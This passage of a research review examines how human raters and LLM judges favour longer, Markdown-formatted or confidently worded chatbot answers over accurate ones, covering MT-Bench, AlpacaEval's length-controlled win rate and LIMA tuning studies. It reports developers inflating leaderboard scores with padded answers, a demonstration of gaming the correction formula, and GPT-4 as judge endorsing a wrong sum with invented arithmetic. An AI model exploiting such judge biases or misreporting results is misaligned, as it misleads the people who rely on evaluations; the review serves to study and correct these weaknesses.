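For a question about coping with stress, the minor errors included advice to sleep for ten hours and to meditate with a professional named John Zen, who doesn't exist. The major errors included advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day and to practice "Floga", a blend of flute-playing and yoga. The answer with bad grammar gave sensible advice but began "Deal with stress, you can do exercise regularly, practicing a meditation".

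A group of 377 American crowd workers compared all the pairs in both orders, 5,280 comparisons in total, and so did GPT-4 and Claude-1. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200. They counted as experts because they held a master's degree from an English-speaking country, so they were careful readers rather than specialists in the subject. All the judges could call a tie.

Wu and Aji turned the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every type of answer starts at 1,000 points and gains or loses points with each comparison. The expected score of answer $A$ against answer $B$, with a tie worth half a win, depends on the gap between their ratings:

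$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 64%. Each cell in the next table gives the rating of the 100-word version, then the 50-word version.

| Type of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 / 970 | 1162 / 1029 | 1482 / 1096 | 1320 / 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 / 1002 | 1137 / 964 | 1415 / 988 | 1265 / 997 |
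| Several minor factual errors | 1032 / 952 | 1024 / 873 | 1206 / 851 | 1182 / 891 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 / 937 | 892 / 832 | 861 / 710 | 979 / 782 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 / 941 | 1138 / 986 | 1213 / 824 | 1126 / 841 |
| Grammar mistakes | 1015 / 921 | 1108 / 855 | 771 / 582 | 904 / 662 |

Crowd workers rated every long answer above every short one. Among the flawed long answers, they rated those with one minor error highest, followed by those with spelling mistakes, several minor errors, several major errors and grammar mistakes. But the gaps are small. By these ratings, a correct answer would score only 59% against one with several major errors. Those errors lowered an answer's rating by 66 points, while halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121.

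Some workers may have clicked nearly at random, which would pull all the ratings toward 1,000. The workers' votes agreed with the experts' barely more often than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.08). But random clicking shrinks every gap between ratings, so it can't explain why length affected the workers' votes more than major errors did.

Experts ranked the flawed long answers quite differently. Answers with spelling mistakes and answers with one minor factual error tied for first, followed by those with grammar mistakes and those with several minor factual errors. Answers with several major factual errors were far behind. The paper's abstract says that judges rated answers with factual errors above answers with bad grammar, but the experts did so only when the answer had a single minor error. Each type of answer appeared in only about 33 of the experts' comparisons, so a rating could easily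 be off by 50 points or more. This makes the order in the middle unreliable, though the low rating for major errors is fairly secure.

GPT-4 ranked the flawed long answers in the same order as the crowd workers, but with much larger gaps. Claude-1's order differed only in ranking the answers with several minor errors above those with spelling mistakes. Both models penalized factual errors heavily and bad grammar even more, rating ungrammatical answers below answers that advised drinking ten cups of coffee a day. GPT-4 scored an answer with several minor errors 110 points higher than a correct answer half as long.

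Some of the preference for long answers is reasonable, since 100 words can hold more useful advice than 50, and the models' prompt listed "level of details" among the criteria. A preference for more advice is harder to defend when some of the advice is wrong.

### Confident wording and overlooked errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models summarize news articles, write product descriptions and answer "how to" questions, and varied the tone by adding a hidden instruction to some requests. The instruction was to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple language, or to use complex language. One group of crowd workers marked specific errors in the answers, and a second group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

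The next table leaves out refusals. A factual error is a false statement about the world, and an inconsistency misrepresents something in the request, for example when a summary changes what the article said.

| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: workers | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistencies: workers | Inconsistencies: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
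| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Workers reported factual errors three times as often in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones, whereas the researchers found them half as often in the cautious answers (12.5% versus 24.6%). The researchers' percentages imply that they checked only 50 to 60 answers per style, so the difference between their two rates could be chance. The gap between the researchers and the workers is much too large to be chance. In the assertive answers, the workers reported about one factual error for every eleven the researchers found, compared with more than one for every two in the cautious answers.

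The instructions changed the content of answers as well as their tone. Models told to be cautious refused 24% of requests, up from 3.5%, and wrote shorter answers with fewer claims that could be wrong. When asked how to make sloe gin, one of them wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin. Cautious answers got the lowest quality ratings, and a low rating would have been fair for this one because it didn't answer the question. Across all the answers, perceived assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that either could be causing the other.

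A later experiment isolated tone better. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a picture of a social situation with an AI-written explanation of whether someone's behavior was acceptable. Some explanations were sound, and in others the researchers removed a necessary step, inserted a contradiction or added an invented detail. They separately and randomly gave each explanation hedging words such as "might" and "perhaps", confident words such as "definitely" and "it is evident that", or neither. Each person saw one explanation and said whether it contained an error.

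People reported an error 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. These figures appear to include the sound explanations, which people flagged 15.5% of the time, so confident wording may have made people less likely to object in general as well as worse at spotting real errors. Confident wording did not make them agree more with the verdict or report more trust in the system. On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 3.70 with hedged wording and 3.78 with confident wording.

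### What an overall score leaves out

Hosking and colleagues also measured how much each type of error lowers an answer's overall rating. One group of workers marked ten types of error in 900 answers written without hidden instructions, and another group gave the answers overall scores. The researchers then fitted a regression to estimate how far the score falls when each error is present. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, while factual errors and inconsistencies had a much smaller effect.

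The workers who marked the errors probably missed most of the factual ones, as they did in the tone experiment. If so, many answers that the regression treated as accurate contained errors, and its estimate of the penalty for an error would be smaller than the penalty for an error that people notice. This hardly matters when reading a win rate, since an error that nobody notices doesn't affect the vote.

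Workers' overall impression of an answer also influences how they mark specific errors. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed workers an answer that a model had written for a different request. Workers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also marked it as containing more factual errors, although it was no less accurate than usual. Asking people to judge accuracy separately therefore doesn't guarantee that their overall impression won't affect the judgment.

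### Padding and order in MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues tested judges for verbosity bias by lengthening answers without introducing errors. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword every item without adding information, and inserted the reworded list before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded version. One original answer explained how cells copy DNA into RNA and use RNA to make proteins, and the padded version explained both steps twice. Claude-v1 praised the padded answer as more in-depth, while GPT-4 pointed out the repetition.

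Their test of position bias used pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question. The table adds results for two weaker judges to the GPT-4 figures given earlier. The remaining few percent of verdicts were in the wrong format.

| Judge | Preferred the padded answer | Same verdict in both orders | Favored the first answer | Favored the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 91.3% | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
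| GPT-3.5 | 91.3% | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.7% | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

Part of Claude-v1's bias was toward the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, it favored the first answer only 11.2% of the time.

The order test is deliberately difficult because two answers from one model can be almost equally good. When GPT-4 compared GPT-3.5 with the untuned LLaMA-13B, it gave the same verdict in both orders 98.8% of the time. It was also more consistent on math and coding questions (86%) than on humanities questions (36%). Order seems to affect the verdict mainly when the two answers are close in quality.

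GPT-4 failed the padding test on only two of the 23 answers, but the test is easy to pass because a repeated list is conspicuous and GPT-4 had written the second copy itself. In Wu and Aji's experiment, where the longer answers contained new material, length affected GPT-4's ratings more than any other judge's.

### Do current judges have the same biases?

The results from 2026 conflict, even for the same models. Norman and colleagues found almost no verbosity bias in 21 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was about 0.01 at most. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) instead altered the answers given to five of those judges. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In other pairs, the answers had the same content, but one was in plain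 prose and the other used Markdown formatting, such as headings, bold type and bullet points.

Soumik's scores in the table are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge always chose the longer or formatted answer.

| Judge | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for expansion (Soumik) | Preference for Markdown (Soumik) |
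|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Soumik's test is better evidence about the effect of length, since the longer answer added no facts. A correlation across naturally occurring answers can be low even if length affects the judge, and these correlations are suspiciously low. People tended to prefer the longer answer in the AlpacaEval data, so a judge that usually agrees with people should show some correlation with length. Norman and colleagues warn that they used one prompt and one measure, and they don't claim that the bias has disappeared.

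Soumik's experiment used 50 pairs, and with that sample the scores for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 are too close to zero to count as a preference either way. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the expansions, which may have made them more appealing to the two Gemini judges. When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of a complete one, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, so the judges that favored padding could still detect missing content.

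Every judge except Llama favored Markdown more strongly than length. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, whereas every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. A preference for formatting could be sensible if it makes answers easier to read, and two people are too few to establish whether readers in general prefer it.

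Norman and colleagues found that position bias varied widely among judges when the two answers differed. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose each position almost equally often, while Gemini 2.5 Flash chose one position about 62% of the time. For the median judge, swapping the answers changed 9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a set of harder questions with objectively correct answers. Soumik called the bias negligible, but he tested it with pairs of identical answers, which even the judges of 2023 always declared ties.

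Other recent tests also found that biases vary from one model to another and between models and people. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), judges based on Llama, Gemma and Qwen favored longer answers by 6 to 11 percentage points, but Skywork, a model trained specifically to predict preferences, did not. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that can also interpret images, and found that rewording an answer at greater length, without changing its meaning, swayed them more than changing the order of the answers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), LLM judges favored answers rewritten to flatter the user roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time.

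### Inability, lack of effort or a taste for presentation

A judge might choose a polished wrong answer because it can't detect the error, doesn't check for one, or values polish more than accuracy. These three causes produce the same vote but need different remedies.

These experiments provide the least evidence about whether judges were unable to detect errors. Wu and Aji chose questions that anyone could follow, and many of their major errors were absurd. Park and colleagues planted contradictions that a reader could find in the explanation itself. An invented name like John Zen's is the best candidate for an error that judges couldn't check. Every group of judges took off few points for a single minor error, but they may reasonably have thought it didn't matter. To isolate the effect of inability, researchers would have to give a judge the correct answer and change nothing else, which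 is roughly what Zheng and colleagues did with their reference-guided judge.

Lack of effort explains the crowd workers' votes better, since nobody needs to look up Floga. Hosking and colleagues told their workers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia, but paid 60 pence for a pair of answers. The median worker earned over £13 an hour, which suggests they spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. Marking errors first also made people's overall scores track those errors more closely.

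Language models can fail in a similar way. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 got the right total, $280, when asked to solve the problem itself. As a judge, it went along with an answer of $295 that it had been shown, declaring it correct and inventing arithmetic to match. In a test on ten math questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases.

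LLM judges show the clearest preference for presentation. The answers in the Markdown and padding tests had no errors to miss, so ignorance and haste can't explain a preference for the longer or tidier version. GPT-4 sometimes noted the major errors in an answer and still chose it over a short correct one. When Wu and Aji asked it to compare only accuracy, the short correct answers scored higher than the long ones with several minor errors (1,158 points to 993), reversing the overall ranking. GPT-4 could therefore identify the more accurate answers but gave accuracy too little weight in its overall verdict.

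The same question did not help the crowd workers. When asked only about accuracy, they still rated short answers with several major errors almost as highly as short correct ones (955 versus 963). Changing the question may be enough to correct a model's judgments, but people who don't check facts need a reason to start checking them.

Asking judge models to reason step by step before deciding reduces the influence of presentation on their choices but doesn't remove it. When Soumik did this, Claude Sonnet 4's preference for Markdown fell from 0.68 to 0.49. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 87% on questions where one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing.

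### Why a confident tone sways judges

Confident wording seems to work mainly by making readers check less. People who know a subject usually hedge less than people who are guessing, so a reader in a hurry can save effort by checking only the claims that sound doubtful. "This might be caused by" also prompts readers to question the cause more than "this is clearly caused by" does. That would fit Park and colleagues' result, in which confident wording reduced the number of reported errors but did not change agreement or trust.

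A tuned model's tone doesn't show how much it knows. The imitation models, for instance, sounded authoritative whether or not they had the facts. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people and models gave advice to quiz-takers, and the people used hedging words about 40% more often than the models did. The researchers suggest that the models' emphatic style earned them trust, but that it may backfire when a quiz-taker already knows the answer is wrong. If so, tone affects a judge's choice most when the judge knows little about the subject.

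Training on human preferences could make the problem worse. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning on such preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. The models also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the training made it more assertive.

How models express certainty also varies by language. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), strong wording made up 80% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty in Mandarin and 42% in English, while in Japanese most were hedges. Results about tone from English-speaking crowd workers may therefore not fully apply to other languages.

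### Planted errors and natural ones

Wu and Aji's crowd workers resemble the people who judged LIMA and the imitation models, so their votes make it much more believable that those earlier judges missed errors. The experiment can't show how many errors were in the answers those judges saw, because Wu and Aji chose the error rate for their own test answers.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to notice than real ones. Floga is sillier than most things a chatbot would write, so it is more striking that crowd workers penalized such answers so little. An invented name in an otherwise sound paragraph is harder to catch than an explanation that goes wrong from the first step. A model's own mistakes also tend to be on subjects where its knowledge is limited, and an ordinary judge may know little about those subjects too. An experimenter who plants errors in answers to easy questions could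 therefore underestimate how often judges miss real ones.

Park and colleagues examined unaltered explanations from six models and found that a missing step was by far the most common flaw, present in roughly 56% to 68% of them. In the experiment, people also found this flaw the hardest to see, reporting an error in 39% of the explanations with a missing step, compared with 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail.

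Models asked to find the same errors also overlooked most missing steps, catching only 31% of them. Describing the types of error in the prompt raised this to 79% without increasing false alarms. A prompt aimed specifically at missing steps raised it to 90%, but the models then wrongly flagged half of the sound explanations.

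## How far answer length explains the win rates

Wu and Aji chose the length of every answer in their experiment. In the comparisons that made small instruction sets famous, length varied along with content, layout and tone, so it is harder to measure how much of the win rate length explains, and estimates differ considerably.

### Unique tokens and GPT-4's verdicts

In their comparison of instruction datasets, Wang and colleagues calculated the average number of unique tokens per answer for each of their 13-billion-parameter models. This average had a correlation of 0.96 with the models' win rates as judged by GPT-4, but the models' MMLU scores barely correlated with their win rates.

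The differences in length probably came from the training data. In the published figures for the twelve datasets, the average length of the training answers correlates with the tuned model's win rate at about 0.9. Answers in Open Assistant, a collection of human-written conversations, average 212 tokens. Tuning on it raised LLaMA's MMLU score only from 42.3 to 43.3, but the resulting model beat text-davinci-003 in 58.1% of comparisons.

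Wang and colleagues then built a dummy judge that ignored content and always chose the answer with more unique tokens. It generally gave the tuned models higher win rates than GPT-4 did, but in a linear fit, its win rates accounted for 91% of the variation in GPT-4's win rates across models (R² = 0.91).

Answer length could predict win rates well even if GPT-4 wasn't judging by length. A win rate averages hundreds of verdicts, so a rule can predict it well while often getting single verdicts wrong. Always picking the longer answer, for example, matched the human majority in only 62% of the *AlpacaEval* comparisons. Datasets with longer answers also had other advantages. ShareGPT, for instance, gave a model practice with real users' requests, which would have helped it win over a judge who cared only about useful advice. The number of unique tokens also partly measures content, because an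 answer that makes more points needs more different words.

Model size also mattered. With the same mixture of human-written training data, the win rate rose from 28.7% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to 43.4% for the 65-billion-parameter version. GPT-4's preferences must have depended on more than length, unless the larger model also wrote much longer answers.

Because GPT-4 does so well on other tasks, Wang and colleagues doubted that it was judging answers by length alone. This is a weak argument, since GPT-4 could solve a word problem and still endorse a wrong solution when acting as a judge. A better reason for caution is that the correlation between length and win rate compares models that also differ in many other ways, so isolating the effect of length requires changing length while keeping the rest fixed.

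### Tuning on the thousand longest answers

Zhao and colleagues noticed that LIMA's training answers were far longer than Alpaca's, partly because LIMA's creators had filtered out short ones. To see how much of LIMA's careful selection a crude rule could replace, they took the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers, without checking their quality, and tuned three base models on them. For comparison, they tuned the same models on LIMA's 1,000 examples, on all 52,000 of Alpaca's, and on a version of AlpaGasus containing the 1,000 Alpaca examples that ChatGPT had graded highest. ChatGPT had given most of the long examples only 3.5 out of 5.

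GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 1,030 requests from five test sets, including LIMA's own 300. It judged each pair in both orders.

| Base model | Average answer, longest 1,000 | Average answer, LIMA | Longest 1,000 wins | Tie | LIMA wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 225 tokens | 212 tokens | 46.3% | 25.4% | 28.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 184 tokens | 208 tokens | 44.2% | 21.9% | 33.9% |
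| Llama 2 13B | 167 tokens | 196 tokens | 36.2% | 19.5% | 44.3% |

With both 7-billion-parameter models, examples chosen by an automatic rule that takes seconds to apply beat LIMA, a set that people had selected and partly written by hand. LIMA won with the 13-billion-parameter model. The margin of error on each lead is about 5 points, so none of the three results is likely to be due to chance. Google's PaLM-2, used as a second judge, picked the same winner in each comparison.

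Length doesn't explain these results well. The Mistral model tuned on the longest Alpaca answers beat its LIMA counterpart while writing shorter answers. LIMA's training answers are about twice as long as those Alpaca answers (531 tokens against 257), but the models tuned on the two sets wrote answers of similar length.

One of the published examples suggests another reason. When asked to plan a five-day trip through Switzerland, the LIMA version of Llama 2 7B recommended the same bar in Basel five times for one evening and ran out of space on the third day. The other model gave a complete, readable itinerary, but it recommended a "famous Meierihne cheese" that does not exist. Most people would choose the second answer, and would not notice the error unless they knew Swiss cheeses.

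On tests with answer keys, LIMA scored higher with Llama 2 7B. The four tests in the next table are ARC (school science questions), MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to).

| Llama 2 7B tuned on | ARC | MMLU | TruthfulQA | Winogrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.0 | 46.6 | 39.0 | 73.7 | 53.1 |
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 53.9 | 47.0 | 40.3 | 71.8 | 53.3 |
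| Longest 1,000 | 56.1 | 45.7 | 44.2 | 70.4 | 54.1 |
| LIMA | 56.4 | 46.7 | 48.5 | 71.8 | 55.9 |
| Longest 1,000, rewritten | 56.7 | 46.8 | 49.6 | 72.5 | 56.4 |

The model tuned on LIMA scored higher on all four tests than the one tuned on the longest 1,000 examples, but GPT-4 preferred the latter's answers by 18 points. The conflict is small, since more than half of LIMA's advantage comes from TruthfulQA, and with the other two base models the two training sets gave equal average scores. MMLU scores hardly changed whichever training set was used, as one would expect if a thousand examples add little knowledge.

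The last row comes from a second experiment, in which Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT criticize and rewrite each of the 1,000 long answers, keeping the content but adjusting the detail, wording and layout, for example by adding bullet points. On AlpacaEval, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 3.2% to 6.0%, although its answers became slightly shorter (1,732 characters, down from 1,810). Style and structure can therefore raise a win rate substantially even when answers don't get longer, though ChatGPT may also have fixed some errors while rewriting.

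### What happened when the lengths were similar

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the model tuned on long answers would keep its lead if its rivals wrote as much. With Llama 2 7B, they blocked the token that ends an answer until a model had written 150 tokens. With Mistral 7B, they prompted the rivals to write a certain number of paragraphs and, in one comparison, prompted the long-answer model to use as few words as possible. GPT-4 judged the answers, and the next table gives the long-answer model's lead over each rival as wins minus losses, in percentage points.

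| Base model | Rival | Lengths after the change (long-answer model, rival) | Lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 202, 199 | 57 | 49 |
| Llama 2 7B | AlpaGasus | 202, 153 | 52 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 184, 197 | 69 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | AlpaGasus | 158, 143 | 53 | 13 |

The long-answer model kept a lead in every case, but Zhao and colleagues went too far in calling their tests conclusive evidence that a length bias was not behind their results. Using prompts to equalize the lengths removed about half of one lead and three quarters of the other. Blocking the end token removed less, but a model forced to write past the end of its answer will often ramble, so the extra text probably helped the rivals little. In one of the two comparisons that blocked the token, the long-answer model also still wrote about a third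 more than its rival.

Some of the lost lead may have reflected better content, because a model that has to fill several paragraphs may also say more that is useful. The drop therefore combines the effect of length with that of any useful content that came with it. None of these tests involved LIMA, but if short answers hurt Alpaca this much here, they probably also lost it many votes in the original study, where LIMA beat it.

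The remaining checks are weaker. People told to ignore length and engaging tone preferred the long-answer model to the one tuned on all of Alpaca in 71.0% of 425 judgments, but nobody knows how well they followed that instruction. Zhao and colleagues also doubled the maximum length of an answer. For their best Llama 2 7B model, average length rose from 1,801 characters to 2,478, and the AlpacaEval win rate stayed at 7.8% to 7.9%. The limit was already 2,048 tokens, though, so the change only affected answers that already ran for pages, and making those longer is unlikely to make any judge prefer them.

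### How the length-controlled win rate works

Rerunning models with new prompts is impractical for a public leaderboard, so Dubois and colleagues asked what AlpacaEval's win rate would have been if the tested model's answers had been as long as those of the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. They had not corrected for length in the original design because people, like the automatic judge, seemed to prefer longer answers. They changed their minds after developers began to move up the leaderboard with ever longer answers.

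Their method is a logistic regression, which predicts a probability from a sum of separate influences. For a request $x$, a tested model $m$ with answer $z_m$ and the baseline $b$ with answer $z_b$, the predicted probability that the judge prefers the tested model is

$$q = \mathrm{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\mathrm{len}(z_m) - \mathrm{len}(z_b)}{s}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

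where $\mathrm{logistic}(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. A sum of zero gives 50%.

The model term is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, whatever the request and however long its answer.

In the length term, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, so the fraction measures the gap in standard deviations. The tanh function flattens out as the gap grows. It gives 0.76 at one standard deviation, 0.96 at two and 0.995 at three, so an answer that is already much longer gains almost nothing from further padding. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's preference in comparisons with this model.

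The instruction term allows for some requests being harder than others for the baseline. Here $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the request, and the two $\psi$ values describe how much that difficulty affects each model's performance. This term does not depend on length, but it makes the other estimates more precise by accounting for some of the variation between requests.

Dubois and colleagues fit the formula in two stages. They first estimate the difficulty of all 805 requests from the results of every model on the leaderboard, more than 120 at the time. They then fit the other coefficients for each model separately, so adding a new model does not change anyone else's score. Finally they set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability for each request, and average the results:

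$$\text{win rate}_{LC} = 100 \times \text{average over } x \text{ of } \mathrm{logistic}\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

Suppose that a model is somewhat weaker than the baseline, with a model term of −0.5, and that $\phi$ is 1. On one request its answer is a full step longer than the baseline's, so the length term is +0.76. If the instruction term is zero, the predicted chance of winning is

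$$\mathrm{logistic}(-0.5 + 0.76) = \mathrm{logistic}(0.26) \approx 56.5\%$$

Without the length term, it is

$$\mathrm{logistic}(-0.5) \approx 37.8\%$$

The raw figure makes the model look slightly better than the baseline, and the corrected one makes it clearly worse.

The result keeps two properties of an ordinary win rate. A model compared with itself gets exactly 50%, and if one model scores 38% against another, the second scores 62% against the first. Dividing a win rate by answer length would not preserve these properties.

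### What the correction changed

To see how easily a developer could game the metric, Dubois and colleagues added an instruction to every request, either to give as much detail as possible or to be concise while still including all the necessary information. The table gives the win rate with each instruction, before and after the correction.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Length-controlled, concise | Length-controlled, detailed |
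|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 6.8% |

Before the correction for length, changing one sentence in the prompt could move GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. After it, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction removed almost all of the effect for Mixtral but less of it for Claude 2.1, which still gained 12 points when it switched from concise answers to detailed ones. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model told to be brief can leave out something useful.

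The leaderboard changed too. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. Several open models with long answers fell, especially those trained on preferences. One of them, a version of Mistral that averaged 2,616 characters per answer, lost eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Dubois and colleagues thought this was consistent with open models having exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers.

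They also checked the new ranking against Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on answers from anonymous models. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement is modest, and their test gave a p-value of 0.07, so chance could explain it.

Two simpler corrections did slightly worse. The first averages the tested model's win rate on requests where it wrote more than the baseline and its win rate on requests where it wrote less (correlation 0.95). The second divides the win rate by a function of the average difference in length (0.96).

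A known correction formula can be gamed. Dubois and colleagues showed this by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. A regression would attribute this model's losses to brevity alone, and the correction raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They therefore added a mild penalty on large values of $\phi$, so that the formula attributes losses to the model first and to length second. The penalty lowered the corrected win rate to 12.2%, still above the raw rate.

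### Useful detail takes space

The main objection to correcting for length is that longer answers often deserve to win. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that length matters mostly because longer answers carry more information. They divide an answer's quality into "desirability", which includes correctness and consistency, and "information mass", which they measure by how unpredictable the text is, given the request.

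Whether a GPT-4 judge rewards a longer answer depends on its content. In one set of experiments, GPT-4 answered the same requests in different ways. Repeating an answer three times adds length but no information, and the repeated version lost to the original more often than it won. Long answers full of unrelated detail also lost. Asking for comprehensive coverage raised the win rate, and asking for only the most important points lowered it.

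GPT-4 can still favor detail that people don't want. In one comparison of answers about whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 preferred an essay of several hundred words, while people preferred the shorter answer.

Hu and colleagues also raised GPT-3.5's win rate with a prompt asking for a "richly detailed" answer that was relevant, logical and accurate. On LIMA's 300 test requests, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.7% to 36.5%. The prompt could improve the content as well as add to it, but it could not have given GPT-3.5 knowledge it lacked.

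They then compared the length-controlled win rate with human votes and concluded that the two were badly misaligned. They proposed AdapAlpaca as an alternative. It has reference answers in five length bands, each 200 words wide, and compares every answer with a reference from its own band. The next table shows the results for three sets of GPT-4 answers. The last column shows how people voted when the reference was about as long as the answer.

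| GPT-4's instruction | People, usual reference | GPT-4 as judge, raw | GPT-4 as judge, length-controlled | People, reference of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues compared the length-controlled figures with the first column of human votes, which the raw win rate matches more closely in every row. But the correction estimates how the comparison would turn out if the answers were equally long, not how people vote on answers of different lengths, so the last column is a closer match for what it estimates. The length-controlled figures differ from that column by 2 to 10 points and the raw ones by 10 to 14, so the correction improved on the raw win rates in Hu and colleagues' own data, although it overshot in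 the first and third rows.

The two columns of human votes also give a rough idea of how much length matters to people. All the answers came from GPT-4, so each figure would be about 50% if the instructions had no effect. The concise answers fell 39 points below that against the usual reference and 20 points below it against a reference of similar length. The detailed answers' advantage shrank from 12 points to 6, and the third set's from 17 to 9. Matching the lengths removed about half of the gap in each case.

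Length explained a smaller share of the gain when training, rather than a prompt, had made the answers longer. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and tends to make the model's answers longer. Hu and colleagues tested three sizes of TÜLU 2, an open assistant, before and after this training. Its answers grew from roughly 200 words to 275. The smallest model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 4.7 points, and by 3.2 when the reference answers were of matching length. For the largest model, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. Between two thirds and five sixths of the improvement therefore remained when length was matched.

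Matching lengths is also an imperfect remedy. GPT-4 may write a worse reference under a word limit than it would without one, and two answers in the same length band can still differ by up to 200 words.

Whether this counts as a bias depends on what one wants to know. The raw votes are informative for someone choosing an assistant, who may well want the one that volunteers more detail. They are poor evidence of whether a small training set produced a more capable model, because a one-line instruction can reverse the result.

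### Models that always write more

To estimate how much length helps a particular model, the correction's regression also needs some requests on which that model wrote more than the baseline and some on which it wrote less, or at least a good range of length differences. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval does not check for this.

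In the earlier example, suppose the model with a term of −0.5 always writes much more than the baseline, so that its length term is +0.76 on every request. The regression can then estimate only the total, 0.26. It could split this total correctly, or it could assign all of it to the model term and none to length. The penalty on $\phi$ favors the second result, which would leave the win rate at 56.5% instead of lowering it to 37.8%. The adjustment therefore removes the benefit of length from a model that is only sometimes long-winded, but may not do so for one that always is.

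D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspected this had happened in one of their experiments. They further tuned an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B in several ways and also tested the resulting models on MixEval-Hard, a set of about 1,000 difficult questions with known answers.

| Training | Change in answer length | Length-controlled win rate | MixEval-Hard, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4 Turbo's answers | +1,883 characters | +7.0 points | +2.5 and +5.1 points |
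| Preferring GPT-4 Turbo's light revisions of the model's own answers | +520 characters | +5.1 points | +7.7 and +6.0 points |

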